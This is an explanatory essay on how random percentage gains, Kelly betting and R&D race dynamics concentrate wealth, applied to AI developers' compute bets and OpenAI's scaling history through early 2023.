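# Do bold early bets concentrate influence in AI as they concentrate wealth?

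## How random percentage gains make wealth unequal

In most countries a small part of the population owns a large part of the wealth. Inheritance, talent and politics all contribute, but chance can produce the same pattern without them. When people gain or lose random percentages of what they already have, year after year, a few end up far richer than the rest, and the richest tend to be among those who staked the most and won. Some companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) also bet heavily and early on making models more capable, and a few of them have become very valuable. Do such bets concentrate influence, meaning the ability to shape how people build, use and govern AI, as they concentrate wealth? The comparison needs a sound account of wealth, and showing that chance could produce extreme inequality does not establish that it produced the inequality that exists.

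### Adding sums and multiplying by percentages

In a multiplicative process, a quantity changes each period by a random percentage of its current size. The value of a share portfolio changes this way, and so does the value of a business whose owner reinvests the profits. Saving from a salary works differently, because the amount a worker saves does not grow in proportion to what is already in the account.

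Over long periods, random percentage gains make wealth much more unequal than random dollar amounts do, because each percentage gain enlarges the base for the next one. Suppose people instead save a random dollar amount each year, averaging $10,000 with a standard deviation of $3,000. After 100 years the average person has $1 million. Good and bad years mostly cancel out, so the standard deviation across people is only $30,000, and someone at the edge of the luckiest 1% has just 7% more than the average.

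*Do Stocks Outperform Treasury Bills?* (Bessembinder, 2018) gives an example in which an investment gains or loses 20% each period with equal probability. After two periods, one investor in four is up 44%, one in four is down 36%, and half are down 4%, because a 20% gain and a 20% loss do not cancel (1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96). The investors break even on average, but three in four have lost money.

In this example, the average growth rate, which is the growth of the mean across all investors, is zero. The typical growth rate, which determines what happens to most investors over many rounds, is the average of the logarithm of the growth factor, here about −2% per period. After 100 rounds, the median investor has about 13% of the original stake. The expected mean is unchanged because a few investors with very many wins make up for the losses of the rest.

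### From equal starts to extreme inequality

Gibrat's law is the rule that percentage growth does not depend on size. If wealth follows it, the logarithm of wealth performs a random walk, with yearly steps as large for the rich as for the poor. According to *Dynamics of Wealth Inequality* (Burda, Wojcieszak and Zuchniak, 2018), if σ is the standard deviation of one year's step, the standard deviation of log wealth across people after t years is σ√t. For a broad range of yearly returns, as long as extreme values are not too common, the distribution of log wealth approaches a bell curve. Wealth itself is then lognormal, with most people bunched near the bottom and a long tail of large fortunes.

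Take a population in which everyone starts with the same wealth and the same skill, and let σ be 0.3. That would suit owners who keep most of their money in one business. In about two years out of three, such an owner ends up somewhere between 26% below and 35% above what typical growth would give. The share of all wealth in the hands of the top 1% is then

top 1% share = Φ(σ√t − 2.326)

where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and 2.326 is the number of standard deviations above the middle at which the top 1% begins. The formula works because counting dollars instead of people moves the bell curve of log wealth upward by σ√t standard deviations and leaves its shape alone. As the years pass, more and more of the dollars lie above the line that only 1% of people cross.

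| Years | Share of the top 1% | Median wealth as a share of mean wealth | Wealth at the edge of the top 1%, as a multiple of the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 96% | 2 |
| 10 | 8% | 64% | 9 |
| 25 | 20% | 32% | 33 |
| 50 | 42% | 11% | 139 |
| 100 | 75% | 1% | about 1,070 |

The formula does not include the average growth rate, so the top share rises as fast in a shrinking economy as in a booming one. Similarly, a common shock, meaning an event that helps or hurts all competitors together, does not change the shares if it multiplies every fortune by the same factor.

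Fargione, Lehman and Polasky (2011) simulated this process in *Entrepreneurs, Chance, and the Deterministic Concentration of Wealth*. They gave each of 100,000 entrepreneurs one unit of capital and drew each person's return every year from the same normal distribution, with an average of 5%. A good year did not raise anyone's chances of another. In their high-variance case, the top 1% held 40% of all wealth in year 50, about the recent US level, and 90% in year 150. (They report the variance of returns as 0.3, but their figures fit the formula only if 0.3 is the standard deviation.) Runs with 10,000 people gave similar results.

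To make the model more realistic, they then let the whole economy boom and slump, with an average return of 8% and a standard deviation of 19%, which matches the US stock market between 1871 and 2009 after inflation. Wealth concentrated as before. When they made successful entrepreneurs more likely to succeed again, it concentrated faster.

Concentration also slows growth in the model economy. While wealth is spread across many independent fortunes, some are always doing well, and total wealth grows at close to the average growth rate. Once a few people hold nearly everything, the total depends on their luck, and its most likely growth rate falls toward that of a single fortune.

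### What stops the spread

Burda and colleagues calculate that if nothing counteracts this process, one person eventually holds almost all the wealth. In reality, top shares have both risen and fallen. Fargione and colleagues put the share of the richest 1% of Americans at between 15% and 40% over the twentieth century, so something must limit this concentration.

The standard way to model a brake is a Kesten process, in which next year's wealth equals this year's wealth times a random factor, plus an amount that does not depend on this year's wealth. That amount can represent savings from wages or a payment from the state. Troude and Sornette (2025), in *Non-Normal Eigenvector Amplification in Multi-Dimensional Kesten Processes*, give the conditions under which the distribution settles down. The typical growth rate of the random factor, γ, must be negative, so most fortunes would shrink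 away without the added amounts. If the factor also exceeds 1 some of the time, a few fortunes still grow very large, and the stable distribution has a power-law tail. In that tail, the proportion of people with wealth above w falls as w to the power −α, so a smaller α means more inequality at the top. When the logarithm of the factor follows a bell curve with variance σ², α = −2γ/σ².

Redistribution fits this form. In the version that Burda and colleagues use, the state takes a fraction β of everyone's wealth each year and divides the proceeds equally. The typical growth rate of a fortune relative to average wealth is then ln(1 − β) − σ²/2. With σ at 0.3, a levy of 2% a year gives an α of about 1.45, so fortunes above any high threshold are 2.7 times as common as fortunes above twice that threshold. With a levy of 5%, α is about 2.1 and the ratio is more than 4. Even a small levy stops the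 distribution from spreading indefinitely, though wealth at the top remains very unequal.

When fortunes typically grow, saving from wages limits the concentration of wealth only if it keeps pace with average wealth. *A Study of UK Household Wealth through Empirical Analysis* (Forbes and Grosskinsky, 2021) analyses this case. Savings otherwise become negligible relative to returns, wealth moves back toward a lognormal distribution, and the richest household's share tends to 100%.

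New entrants limit the concentration of wealth if they replace old fortunes. In models of income, young workers on starting wages replace retirees, and this turnover is enough to produce a stable distribution. Heirs, however, do not start from the bottom. When Fargione and colleagues split each estate between two heirs about every 80 years, the rate of concentration hardly changed. Immigrants with average wealth slowed concentration slightly, while immigrants with little wealth sped it up. A tax on inherited fortunes stopped concentration, even though it applied to only the top 0.1%. The more volatile the returns, the higher the level at which the top share settled.

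### Models in which people trade with each other

In the yard-sale model, unlike the models so far, one person's gain is another's loss. Two people meet at random and flip a fair coin for a fixed fraction of the poorer one's wealth. The bet is fair in dollars and total wealth never changes, yet nearly all of it ends up with one person. This happens because the same stake is a larger percentage of the poorer person's wealth than of the richer person's. If the stake is 20% for one and 1% for the other, a win followed by a loss at those percentages costs the poorer person 4% and the richer person 0.01%. Gibrat's law fails here because percentage swings are smaller for the rich.

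Wealth can concentrate even when neither side of a trade loses. In *A Simple Mechanism Causing Wealth Concentration*, each trade adds to the traders' wealth, and richer agents trade more often, in proportion to their wealth. The expected change in any agent's share of total wealth is exactly zero, yet wealth concentrated from every starting distribution the researchers tried. A share that changes at random, with no tendency to rise or fall, can settle only near 0% or 100%.

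Exchange can also narrow wealth gaps. In a model by the physicists Jean-Philippe Bouchaud and Marc Mézard, trade moves wealth on balance from rich to poor, which has the same effect as redistribution and gives a power-law tail. Burda and colleagues instead had the richer party gain from each meeting. A strong enough levy still produced a stable distribution, a weak one did not, and at levels in between the population could separate into wealth classes with gaps between them. Independent growth better describes investors who put money into unrelated businesses, while the exchange models are closer to rivals who divide a fixed market.

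### Shares: a few companies make most of the gains

Stock markets offer the longest record of compounding. Bessembinder compared the lifetime return of every common stock on the main US exchanges from 1926 to 2016 with the return on one-month Treasury bills, which are short loans to the US government. Only 42.6% of the stocks did better than the bills. When he rounded lifetime returns to the nearest 5%, the most common result was a loss of 100%. About 25,300 companies together created nearly $35 trillion of wealth beyond what the bills would have paid. Ninety of them accounted for over half of it, and the best 4% accounted for all of it, because the other 96% as a group only matched the bills.

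Chance and compounding alone can produce this kind of lopsidedness. Bessembinder simulated stocks that all had the same expected return of 0.5% a month. Over ten years the mean gain was 82%, but with a monthly standard deviation of 20%, close to the 18% he found for actual individual stocks, the median stock lost 85%.

The concentration has since increased. *One Hundred Years in the U.S. Stock Markets* (Bessembinder, 2026) extends the data to the end of 2025. Over the full century, 46 companies account for half of the net $91 trillion in stock-market wealth created. The nine years from 2017 contributed $48 trillion of that total. Half of those recent gains came from 13 companies, and the chipmaker Nvidia alone made up more than 9%. *Do stocks outperform Treasury bills?*, a W. P. Carey School of Business web page on this research, reports a similar pattern worldwide, with 2.4% of companies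 creating all the net stock-market wealth between 1991 and 2020.

A stock can build a very high cumulative return over many decades without spectacular years. The 30 stocks with the highest cumulative returns since 1926 had a median return of 13% a year and had been on the market for almost 94 years on average. Over the century, the tobacco company Altria returned 16.5% a year and Vulcan Materials, which produces construction stone, returned 14.0%, so a dollar invested in Altria grew to almost nine times as much as a dollar invested in Vulcan.

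A few companies become giants both when all companies have equal prospects and when a few are better than the rest, so researchers can't tell from final results whether the winners were merely lucky. They need to follow the same owners over time and see whether high returns recur.

### Households: high returns recur

Norway taxes wealth, so its residents report what they own every year, and banks and other third parties supply much of the information. Fagereng, Guiso and colleagues (2020), in *Heterogeneity and Persistence in Returns to Wealth*, used these records for all taxpayers from 2004 to 2015. Weighted by wealth, the average return on net worth was 3.8% a year after inflation, with a standard deviation across individuals of 8.6%. Returns rose with wealth, and people at the 90th percentile of net worth had returns 18 percentage points higher than people at the 10th, or 10 points higher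 after tax.

Fagereng and colleagues fitted a statistical model of each person's yearly return to separate luck from lasting differences between people. Characteristics such as wealth, the mix of assets and exposure to market risk explained about a third of the variation. Adding a fixed component for each person, which captures whatever keeps their returns high or low year after year, raised this to a half. Year-to-year luck can account for at most the other half, part of which is probably measurement error. The individual components had a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. They mattered even for insured bank deposits, where nobody earns more by taking more risk.

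Swedish data suggest a different reason for the gap in returns. Bach, Calvet and Sodini (2020), in *Rich Pickings?*, used the full balance sheet of every Swedish resident from 2000 to 2007 to estimate the return each household could expect from its assets, given their risks. The expected return on total assets, before subtracting debt, exceeded the risk-free rate by 2.2% a year for the poorest tenth of households, 6.2% for households just inside the top 1%, and 7.9% for the top 0.01%. The study found no sign that the rich pick better investments. It attributes their higher returns to bearing more of the market-wide risk that other people avoid.

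The two studies disagree partly because they measure different things. The Norwegian study values private companies at their tax value and measures the returns people actually received. Bach and colleagues value them by comparison with traded companies and measure expected returns, since eight or eleven years is a short time in which to tell a good investor from a lucky one. Norwegians also hold few listed shares and funds, worth 7.6% of GDP compared with 34.3% in Sweden, so market risk can explain less in Norway. The case for skill is weakest for private businesses, where the result depends most on how they are valued. It is stronger for bank deposits, although the skill there may be only paying attention to interest rates.

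Both studies find that returns differ widely between people, that some of the differences persist, and that richer people earn higher returns. Bach and colleagues also compared twins and found that they had similar expected returns, which points to lasting personal traits. Within twin pairs, the link between wealth and expected return was as strong as in the whole population, so wealth itself seems to matter too.

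The Swedish data also indicate that luck matters most among the very richest. The yearly risk specific to a household's own holdings had a standard deviation of 6% to 9% for most of the population and 27.5% for the top 0.01%, who keep much of their wealth in individual companies. The worked example with σ at 0.3 therefore describes the very richest fairly well, but almost nobody else. Starting from equality, luck alone would take about 350 years to give the top 1% a fifth of all wealth if σ were 0.08, compared with 25 years at 0.3. Over a generation, average returns varied far more among the top 0.01% than among ordinary households, which Bach and colleagues attribute mainly to the risk of owning private companies.

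### Luck alone is too slow

In *The Dynamics of Inequality*, Gabaix, Lasry and colleagues (2016) tested whether random percentage growth could explain how quickly top incomes have risen in the US, where the top 1%'s share of income has grown by at least five percentage points since the 1970s. They took a standard model in which incomes grow by random percentages and workers retire after 30 years on average, and raised the variance of the yearly changes from 0.01 in 1973 to 0.025. This makes the top much more unequal in the long run, but the model changed far too slowly to match the record. It took about 20 years to move halfway to its new distribution, and for measures that give most weight to the highest incomes, the half-life approached 100 years. Greater volatility soon affects people in the middle, but it changes the very top only after some people have had many lucky years in a row.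 The mismatch was smaller for wages alone, but it remained.

Their data are on income, but they argue that the objection applies equally to random-growth models of wealth. They quote the economist Erzo Luttmer making the same point about companies: "Gibrat implies 750-year-old firms." If companies became giants through luck alone, the giants would have to be very old, but many are young.

Two departures from Gibrat's law can fix the model. Some people's wealth can grow persistently faster than others', or growth can increase with wealth. In the first case, after t years, luck spreads log wealth by σ√t, while lasting differences in growth rates with standard deviation s spread it by s × t. Suppose the 5-point differences in Norway lasted a lifetime, so that s is 0.05. With σ at 0.3, their effect would overtake that of luck after 36 years, and the top 1% would hold 35% of wealth after 25 years,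 compared with 20% from luck alone. With σ at 0.08, it would overtake luck in less than three years. Nobody has shown that people keep such an advantage for life, since the Norwegian data cover only eleven years of returns, but even a fading advantage would matter more than luck for most households. Luck is most plausible as the main explanation at the very top, among people with most of their money in one or two companies.

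Forbes and Grosskinsky combined British wealth surveys with lists of billionaires and fitted a model in which the rate of return rises in proportion to wealth to the power 0.075. Under this rule, a fortune 10,000 times larger earns about twice the rate. The model reproduces the power-law tail in the British data, which a lognormal curve does not. Fargione and colleagues had found that a lognormal curve fitted US wealth in 1995 better than a power law, so the shape of the whole distribution is less settled than the shape of its top.

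The timing of luck also matters when returns rise with wealth. An early gain is then worth more than a late one because it raises the expected rate of return in every later year. Under Gibrat's law, a 50% gain multiplies final wealth by 1.5 whether it comes in the first year or the thirtieth.

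## How the size of a bet changes who ends up richest

The models so far mostly take the size of people's gains and losses as given. But investors and business owners choose how much of their wealth to put at risk, and this choice affects both their chance of reaching the top and how far ahead they are if they get there. Bet size here means the share of a bettor's own resources staked on an uncertain outcome, so a $1 million stake is a small bet for a billionaire but a bet of everything for someone who owns $1 million.

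### The bet size with the highest typical growth

Suppose a bettor can repeatedly stake any fraction of their money on an even-money bet that they win 60% of the time. If they stake a fraction f, a win multiplies their money by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Over many rounds they win close to 60% of the time, so their typical growth rate per round is

g(f) = 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f)

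Raising the stake f adds to growth through wins at a rate of 0.6/(1 + f) and subtracts from it through losses at a rate of 0.4/(1 − f). Growth is highest where these rates are equal, so 0.6(1 − f) = 0.4(1 + f), which gives f = 0.2.

This is the Kelly fraction, the bet size that gives the highest typical growth rate. John Kelly published the idea in 1956. *A Quantum Double-or-Nothing Game* gives the formula for even-money bets as 2p − 1, where p is the probability of winning. For a bet at other odds, the Kelly fraction is the edge (the average profit per dollar staked) divided by the odds. *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections* (Ziemba, 2016) gives the example of a bettor with a 14% edge, who should stake 14% of their money at even odds but only 2.8% at odds of 5 to 1, because the long shot loses more often.

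| Bet size | Average growth per round | Typical growth per round | Median wealth after 100 rounds, as a multiple of the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% | 1.5% | 4.5 |
| 0.2 | 4% | 2.0% | 7.5 |
| 0.3 | 6% | 1.5% | 4.4 |
| 0.4 | 8% | −0.2% | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 10% | −3.4% | 0.03 |
| 1 | 20% | total loss | 0 |

The average growth rate rises with the bet size because the odds favour the bettor. The typical growth rate peaks at a bet size of 0.2 and turns negative at about 0.39. A gain and a loss of the same percentage leave the bettor poorer, so people who bet half of what they have every time will usually lose nearly all of it.

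### A thousand people who stake everything

Suppose 1,000 people stake all their money in every round, while another 1,000 stake the Kelly fraction, 0.2 of their money. Everyone starts with one unit, and the bets are independent. A single loss ruins an all-in bettor, leaving them unable to bet in later rounds.

The chance of winning ten times in a row is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, so after 10 rounds about six all-in bettors are left, each with 1,024 units. On average, the all-in bettors together have about 6,190 units and the Kelly bettors about 1,480, so the few survivors hold about 81% of the combined total. About six Kelly bettors have also won all ten rounds, but with the same luck they have only 6.2 units each.

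After 20 rounds, the chance that any of the 1,000 all-in bettors has money left is under 4%. Anyone who did would have more than a million units, so the all-in group's expected wealth is about 38,000 units, 17 times that of the Kelly bettors. But in more than 96% of cases, the Kelly bettors own everything.

Adding more all-in bettors delays their disappearance only a little. With 1,000 of them, the expected number of survivors falls below one after 13 or 14 rounds, and with a million it does so after 27.

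When the game is short, it takes very few bold bettors for one to end up richest. If five people go all in for three rounds, the chance that at least one survives is about 70%, and any survivor has 8 times the starting sum. A Kelly bettor who wins all three rounds has only 1.7 times the starting sum. Bold bettors therefore end up richest when there are many of them or when there are few rounds, and they are wiped out when there are many rounds. In an industry of a handful of companies that have each made only a few very large bets, as AI developers arguably have, a bold company is likely to be in front whether or not its boldness was wise.

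The same thing happens more slowly with less extreme bets. Of 1,000 people who stake half their money each time, about four will win at least 18 of the first 20 rounds, which leaves them with at least 370 times their starting money. A Kelly bettor with 18 wins has 17 times their starting money. The median person who stakes half has lost about half their money by then. The richest of these 1,000 people would typically stay ahead of the richest of 1,000 Kelly bettors for about 400 rounds, so people who bet too much can remain the richest for hundreds of rounds while most people who bet the same way grow poorer.

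### Ruin and very bad luck at smaller stakes

A bettor who always stakes a fraction of their remaining money never reaches zero, provided they can divide it without limit. Many real stakes do not shrink after a loss, because a laboratory or a factory costs the same after a bad year. Whelan (2025), in *The Gambler's Ruin with Asymmetric Payoffs*, calculates the risk of ruin for a gambler who keeps staking 1% of their original wealth until they have either tripled it or lost it all. With the same expected return of 1% on every bet, the chance of ruin is 13% if a win pays even money, 34% if it pays twice the stake, and 64% if it pays 20 times the stake.

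When the expected return is −1%, long shots become the better choice because they lower the chance of ruin, from 98% at even money to 71% when a win pays 20 times the stake. A gambler at a disadvantage tends to lose money over a long series of small bets, so their best hope is an early, large win.

Even Kelly bettors can do very badly. Ziemba reports a simulation in which a bettor makes 700 bets, each with a 14% edge. In 1,000 runs, the median bettor finished with 17 times the starting sum, 166 finished with more than 100 times that sum, and the unluckiest lost 98% of it. Many investors prefer to stake half the Kelly fraction. In the same simulation, this cut the median to 8 times the starting sum, and only one bettor finished with more than 100 times that sum, but the proportion who lost at least half their money fell from about 8% to 1%.

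The advantage of the Kelly fraction can also take a long time to appear. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* finds that betting the Kelly fraction almost dominates other strategies within a moderate number of rounds when risk is low, but that the long run "can be quite long" when risk is high. Many business ventures are high-risk.

### Who takes over a market

Unlike a casino's fixed odds, market prices depend on what everyone else is buying, so a strategy that wins against one set of rivals may lose against another. Economists have asked since the 1950s whether markets nevertheless weed out all but the best investors and companies. Blume and Easley review the answers in *Market Competition and Selection* (2007).

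In a model that the two published in 1992, investors save part of their wealth and divide it among assets that each pay out in only one possible outcome. If one investor's rule gives a higher expected logarithmic growth rate of wealth share than any other, that investor ends up with all the wealth. The winning rule, a form of Kelly betting, is to save at least as large a fraction as anyone else and divide the savings in proportion to the true probabilities of the outcomes. In the 60% example, a bettor who puts 60% of their money on winning and 40% on losing, both at even odds, ends up with the same amount as one who stakes 20% on winning and keeps the rest.

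In *Globally Evolutionarily Stable Portfolio Rules*, Evstigneev, Hens and Schenk-Hoppé reach a similar result for assets that pay dividends indefinitely, such as shares. In their model, all investors consume the same fraction of their wealth and divide the rest among the assets in fixed proportions. The only such rule that survives from every starting point is to invest in proportion to expected dividends. Investors who use it eventually own the whole market, even if they start with very little.

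These results depend on people following fixed rules. Blume and Easley study investors who instead plan their saving and consumption over time and can trade claims on every possible outcome. They find that if the economy's total resources are bounded, survival depends on patience and accurate beliefs, and attitudes to risk do not affect it. An investor who wrongly considers an outcome impossible sells all claims on it, and so owns nothing if it occurs.

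If investors cannot trade on some outcomes, even those with accurate beliefs may not end up richest. Optimists can push the price of an asset so high that better-informed investors sensibly choose to spend more now and save less. Their share of wealth then shrinks, and the optimists end up with most of it.

Market selection does not reliably favour companies that maximize profit. Blume and Easley describe a model by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner in which a company maximizes the expected value of the dividends it pays its owners. It pays out everything above a certain level of reserves, so a long enough run of losses eventually bankrupts it. The companies most likely to survive keep more money in reserve than their owners would like.

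In the yard-sale model, where two people bet a fraction of the poorer one's wealth, bet size also determines whether one person ends up with everything. *Multiplicative Asset Exchange with Arbitrary Return Distributions* (Moukarzel, 2011) shows that this happens whenever the poorer person's typical growth rate is negative, even if that person has an edge. If the poorer person wins 60% of the time, one person ends up with everything when the stake exceeds about 39% of the poorer person's wealth. If the stake equals the Kelly fraction, wealth settles into a stable distribution in which the top 1% hold about 6% of it.

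### Whether winning most of the time is the right goal

The market results describe who ends up with the wealth, but some readers took them as advice on how to bet. The economist Paul Samuelson spent decades objecting to this. In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (1979), he granted that a Kelly bettor will almost certainly beat him over enough rounds, but denied that this was a reason to bet that way. *The "Fallacy" of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing* (Samuelson 2011, a reprint of an earlier paper) argues that the strategy is not generally the best one for any finite number of rounds, however large. Someone who values every extra dollar equally should stake everything each time, because this gives the highest expected wealth after any fixed number of rounds. Someone who fears losses more than a Kelly bettor does should stake less than the Kelly bettor's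 0.2.

Ziemba accepts Samuelson's theoretical points but thinks the practical case for Kelly betting still holds. The strategy gives the highest median wealth and the shortest expected time to reach a distant goal. Many people want those things, and they can stake half the Kelly fraction if the swings are too large for them.

*The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* (Peters, 2011) defends the typical growth rate on other grounds. A bettor lives through one sequence of wins and losses and can't collect the average over all the sequences that might have occurred. Peters therefore argues that growth over time is a property of multiplicative gambles and doesn't depend on the bettor's tastes. He also warns that people can justify reckless bets by choosing a utility function that favors them. His argument is persuasive for someone who faces many similar bets, but less so for a single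 large bet, because growth settles near the typical rate only over many bets.

Wanting long-run growth is not enough to determine how much to bet. *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* proposes dividing the typical growth rate by its standard deviation. By this measure, the best choice for the 60% bet is not to bet at all.

People who plan to give their money away have a reason to take more risk. Suppose a donor with $100,000 can make one bet with a 10% chance of paying 10,000 times the stake. The Kelly fraction is just under 10%, so a Kelly bettor would stake about $10,000. Staking $50,000 would give five times the expected gain. If thousands of others fund the same cause, losing the $50,000 would hardly change the cause's total funding. Even a donor who wants that total to grow at the highest typical rate should therefore bet far more than the Kelly fraction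 of their own money.

This argument works only for risks that other donors do not share. A stock market crash makes most donors poorer at once, just when an extra dollar would do the most good. The argument is therefore stronger for founding a risky company than for buying more shares, although the high average return on shares may justify buying them anyway. The argument also weakens as a donor comes to provide a large part of the cause's money, because their losses then affect the whole cause.

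Similar reasoning applies to investors who want influence and think it depends on their share of the world's wealth. A small investor's expected share rises in proportion to their expected gains from independent bets, so they have little reason to avoid such risks. They should be more cautious about risks that affect everyone's wealth at once, because an extra dollar is a smaller share of a richer world. But these calculations leave out later opportunities, which a ruined investor could not take.

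In the blog post *Dreamtime Finance*, economist Robin Hanson predicts that funds that follow nearly Kelly rules and reinvest most of their gains will eventually dominate financial prices, unless the world coordinates to block them. One reply was that such funds would dominate in most possible worlds, but investors who maximize average wealth would own more on average across all worlds. Most of that wealth would be in the few worlds where they became extraordinarily rich, which someone might reasonably prefer. Hanson agreed about the averages but saw little reason to expect anyone to observe such investors winning.

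In the all-in example, nearly all the expected wealth after 20 rounds is in under 4% of cases. The typical growth rate is a better guide than the average growth rate to who will be rich after many rounds. But the average explains why a founder who wants to do something enormous, and doesn't mind probably failing, might stake everything.

### Whether leaders or laggards take more risk

In a race between companies, the best amount of risk also depends on who is ahead. *R&D Competition When Firms Choose Variance* (Cabral, 2003) models a race with no fixed end in which two companies choose between a safe and a risky technology. It gives conditions under which the leader chooses the safe one and the follower chooses the risky one, much as a losing football team sends every player forward. *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices*, an earlier model with two stages of innovation, also finds that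 the follower is more likely to choose the riskier option, while the leader invests more.

*Go For Broke or Play it Safe?* (Anderson and Cabral, 2007) models two players whose choices affect how much the gap between them fluctuates but not its average direction. Patient players take risks when they are well behind and play safe when they are well ahead. When they are nearly level, both take risks, so one of them soon becomes dominant and then has reason to play safe.

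Contests with a single prize can have a similar effect. According to *Risk taking and effort provision in tournaments with overconfident players* (2025), two rational players of equal ability both choose high risk and then make little effort. Players who overestimate how much their ability contributes may choose less risk than rational ones, so bold bets are weak evidence that a company's managers are overconfident.

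In *Hail Mary Pass* (2023), a follower who is not too far behind stays in the race because a risky move might close the gap. If risky moves become too predictable to offer that chance, even a tiny lead makes the follower give up.

Companies also choose which research path to follow, and the laggard's choice can make its position worse. *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) gives the example of two laboratories with fixed budgets that must each pick a ceramic material for a better superconductor. If they choose the same material, they both succeed or both fail, and the gap stays the same. The laggard can catch up only by choosing a different material, so the leader would like to copy the laggard's choice to protect its lead.

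When both materials are equally promising, each laboratory picks at random. If one is slightly better, the leader picks it more than half the time and the laggard less than half. For example, the better material might have a 50% chance of working and the other a 45% chance. If the leader picks the better one and the laggard picks the other, the lead has a 27.5% chance of growing and a 22.5% chance of shrinking, so it grows on average. The laggard accepts these odds because copying the leader would certainly keep it behind.

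This result has limits. If one path is much better than the other, both companies take it. Cabral also assumes that the companies choose at the same time and that there are only two. In a two-boat sailing race, he notes, the leader can protect its lead by copying the other boat's course, but in a race with many boats it can't copy every rival. He suspects that research races work the same way.

Someone who is behind should sometimes make a smaller bet. In *The growth of relative wealth and the Kelly criterion*, Lo, Orr and Zhang (2018) consider an investor who wants the largest expected share of the wealth they and a rival hold together, when both can buy the same two assets. If the rival bets slightly more than the Kelly fraction, a richer investor should also bet more than it, and a poorer one should bet less. If the rival bets slightly less than the Kelly fraction, the richer investor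 should also bet less than it, and the poorer one should bet more. An investor whose wealth equals the rival's should stay close to the Kelly fraction. As in Cabral's race, the richer side gains by imitating its rival and the poorer side by being different. A laggard whose rival is already gambling heavily may therefore do best to play safe and wait for the rival to fail.

Leaders are cautious in Cabral's models because he assumes that the rewards of a larger lead level off, so a leader would lose more by being caught than it would gain by pulling further ahead. Most earlier models of growing leads assume the opposite, so the leader makes the greater effort because it has the most to gain. A company that keeps making very large bets after taking the lead may therefore expect the rewards to keep rising, or may doubt that its lead is safe.

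## The view that early capability bets compound as wealth does

The largest bets in AI pay for compute, the processing capacity that trains and runs AI models. On one view, a successful bet on compute helps a developer as a good year helps an investor, by enlarging the base for every later percentage gain. A developer that won an early bet would then stay ahead even if its later bets did no better than anyone else's.

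### The compute feedback loop

A developer trains a language model by having it predict the next piece of text a vast number of times and adjusting it after each error. A larger training run, with a bigger model, more text and more compute, produces a model that predicts better and is also better at tasks such as translation and programming. A better model attracts more paying customers and investors, whose money buys the compute for a larger run. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, calls this the compute feedback loop. OpenAI's chief financial officer describes the same sequence in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026) and writes that "the cycle compounds."

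More compute improves a model's predictions, but with sharply diminishing returns. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay by Gwern Branwen, uses a formula from OpenAI's research in which loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.048. Ten times as much compute therefore cuts loss by only about 10%, and cutting it by another 10% requires another tenfold increase.

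The loop can continue only if people will pay far more for each of these small improvements. Suppose that C units of compute bring in revenue of bCᵃ, and that each dollar of revenue pays for k units of compute in the next round. Then

growth factor of compute per round = kb × Cᵃ⁻¹

If a is 1, ten times the compute brings in ten times the revenue, and compute grows by the same percentage in every round, as wealth does on average under Gibrat's law. If a is less than 1, that percentage falls as the developer gets larger, and if a is more than 1, it rises.

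According to Friar, OpenAI's compute grew 9.5-fold between 2023 and 2025, and its revenue run rate, which is recent revenue extended to a full year, grew about tenfold. Those figures imply a value of *a* very close to 1. They don't prove that better models caused the growth, because OpenAI also needs compute to serve its customers and would have to buy more whenever demand rose for any reason.

When *a* is 1, a lead lasts but does not widen in relative terms. If two developers both triple their compute every year and one starts a year earlier, the early starter always has three times as much compute as the other, although the absolute gap triples every year.

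### OpenAI's bet on scaling, 2018 to early 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory and had trouble finding anyone to pay for the compute it wanted. The technology news site GeekWire traced OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft through more than 200 documents from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI. The record is partial because Musk's side chose the latest documents to support his case. In 2017, OpenAI asked Microsoft for 10,000 servers to train a system that could beat the best human players of the video game Dota 2. A Microsoft executive called the cost "a non-starter", and OpenAI went to Google instead. In January 2018, Microsoft's head of AI research wrote that he had visited OpenAI a year earlier and seen no sign of an immediate breakthrough. Fortune (2019) reported that Musk, the biggest initial donor, reduced his commitment soon afterward.

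OpenAI produced its first GPT language model in 2018 and followed it in 2019 with GPT-2, which had about 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). In March 2019, when it had about 100 employees, OpenAI (2019) announced that it would scale "much faster than we'd planned" and would need billions of dollars. To raise the money, it set up a company that could take investment and capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. A bet that pays 100 times the stake breaks even on average if it succeeds 1% of the time, so investing could make sense even to someone who thought that OpenAI would probably fail.

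Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI that July in return for the exclusive right to provide OpenAI's cloud computing and a license to sell its technology. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had become "very, very worried" about Google's advantage in training models. Bill Gates wanted Microsoft to develop its own models, but Scott and the chief executive, Satya Nadella, concluded that OpenAI's work on large language models was more promising than other approaches. OpenAI had no product to sell. When it announced the deal, OpenAI (2019) said that building one would mean changing its focus, so it planned to license its technology instead. According to Fortune (2019), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that October that the company would probably need more capital than any non-profit had ever raised.

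GPT-3 followed in May 2020. It had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2, and cost an estimated $5 million in compute. Its loss was close to what the formula predicted, but nobody had known which abilities would come with that loss. It turned out that GPT-3 could learn new tasks from a few examples, without any training for them. Gwern had expected the benefits of scale to weaken so much by 100 billion parameters that larger models would be hard to justify. GPT-3 was a small business, with revenue that You and Bye put at tens of millions of dollars a year at most.

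In March 2021, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $2 billion more in OpenAI, but it did not disclose the agreement until 2023. In 2022, according to notes by Mira Murati, an OpenAI executive, the goal people at the company cited most often was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Microsoft needed to see that revenue before it invested again, perhaps as much as $10 billion.

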